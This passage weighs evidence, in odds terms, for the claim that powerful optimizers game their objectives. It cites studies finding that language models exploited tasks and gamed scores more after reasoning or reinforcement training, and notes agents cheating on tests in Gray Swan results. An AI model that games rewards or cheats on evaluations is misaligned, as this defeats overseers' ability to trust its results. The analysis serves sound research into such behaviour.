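Some of the strongest evidence for the claim comes from language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after reasoning training in all four pairs of models they compared. If that result had a probability of 0.8 with the claim true and 0.4 with it false, it would double the odds that the claim is true. About 13 independent, clean successes in closed domains would cancel that doubling. Thaman found that DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base but learned mainly by reinforcement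 learning, exploited 13.9%. Both studies include models built on that base, so their results overlap and shouldn't count as two separate doublings.

In Gray Swan's results, by contrast, several of the most capable agents cheated least. But their developers had worked to reduce cheating, so the low rates may reflect better training and tests rather than a general tendency of strong optimizers to behave well.

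The most informative case would be a powerful optimizer with an open-world goal, an incomplete score it could manipulate, and nobody correcting it. If it did well for years, that would be strong evidence against the classic claim. If the probability of such a success is 0.1 when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false, seeing one would shift the odds against the claim by a factor of five. Nobody has run such a test, and it would be reckless to try. Recommender systems are the closest existing case, but their owners have revised the objectives many times.
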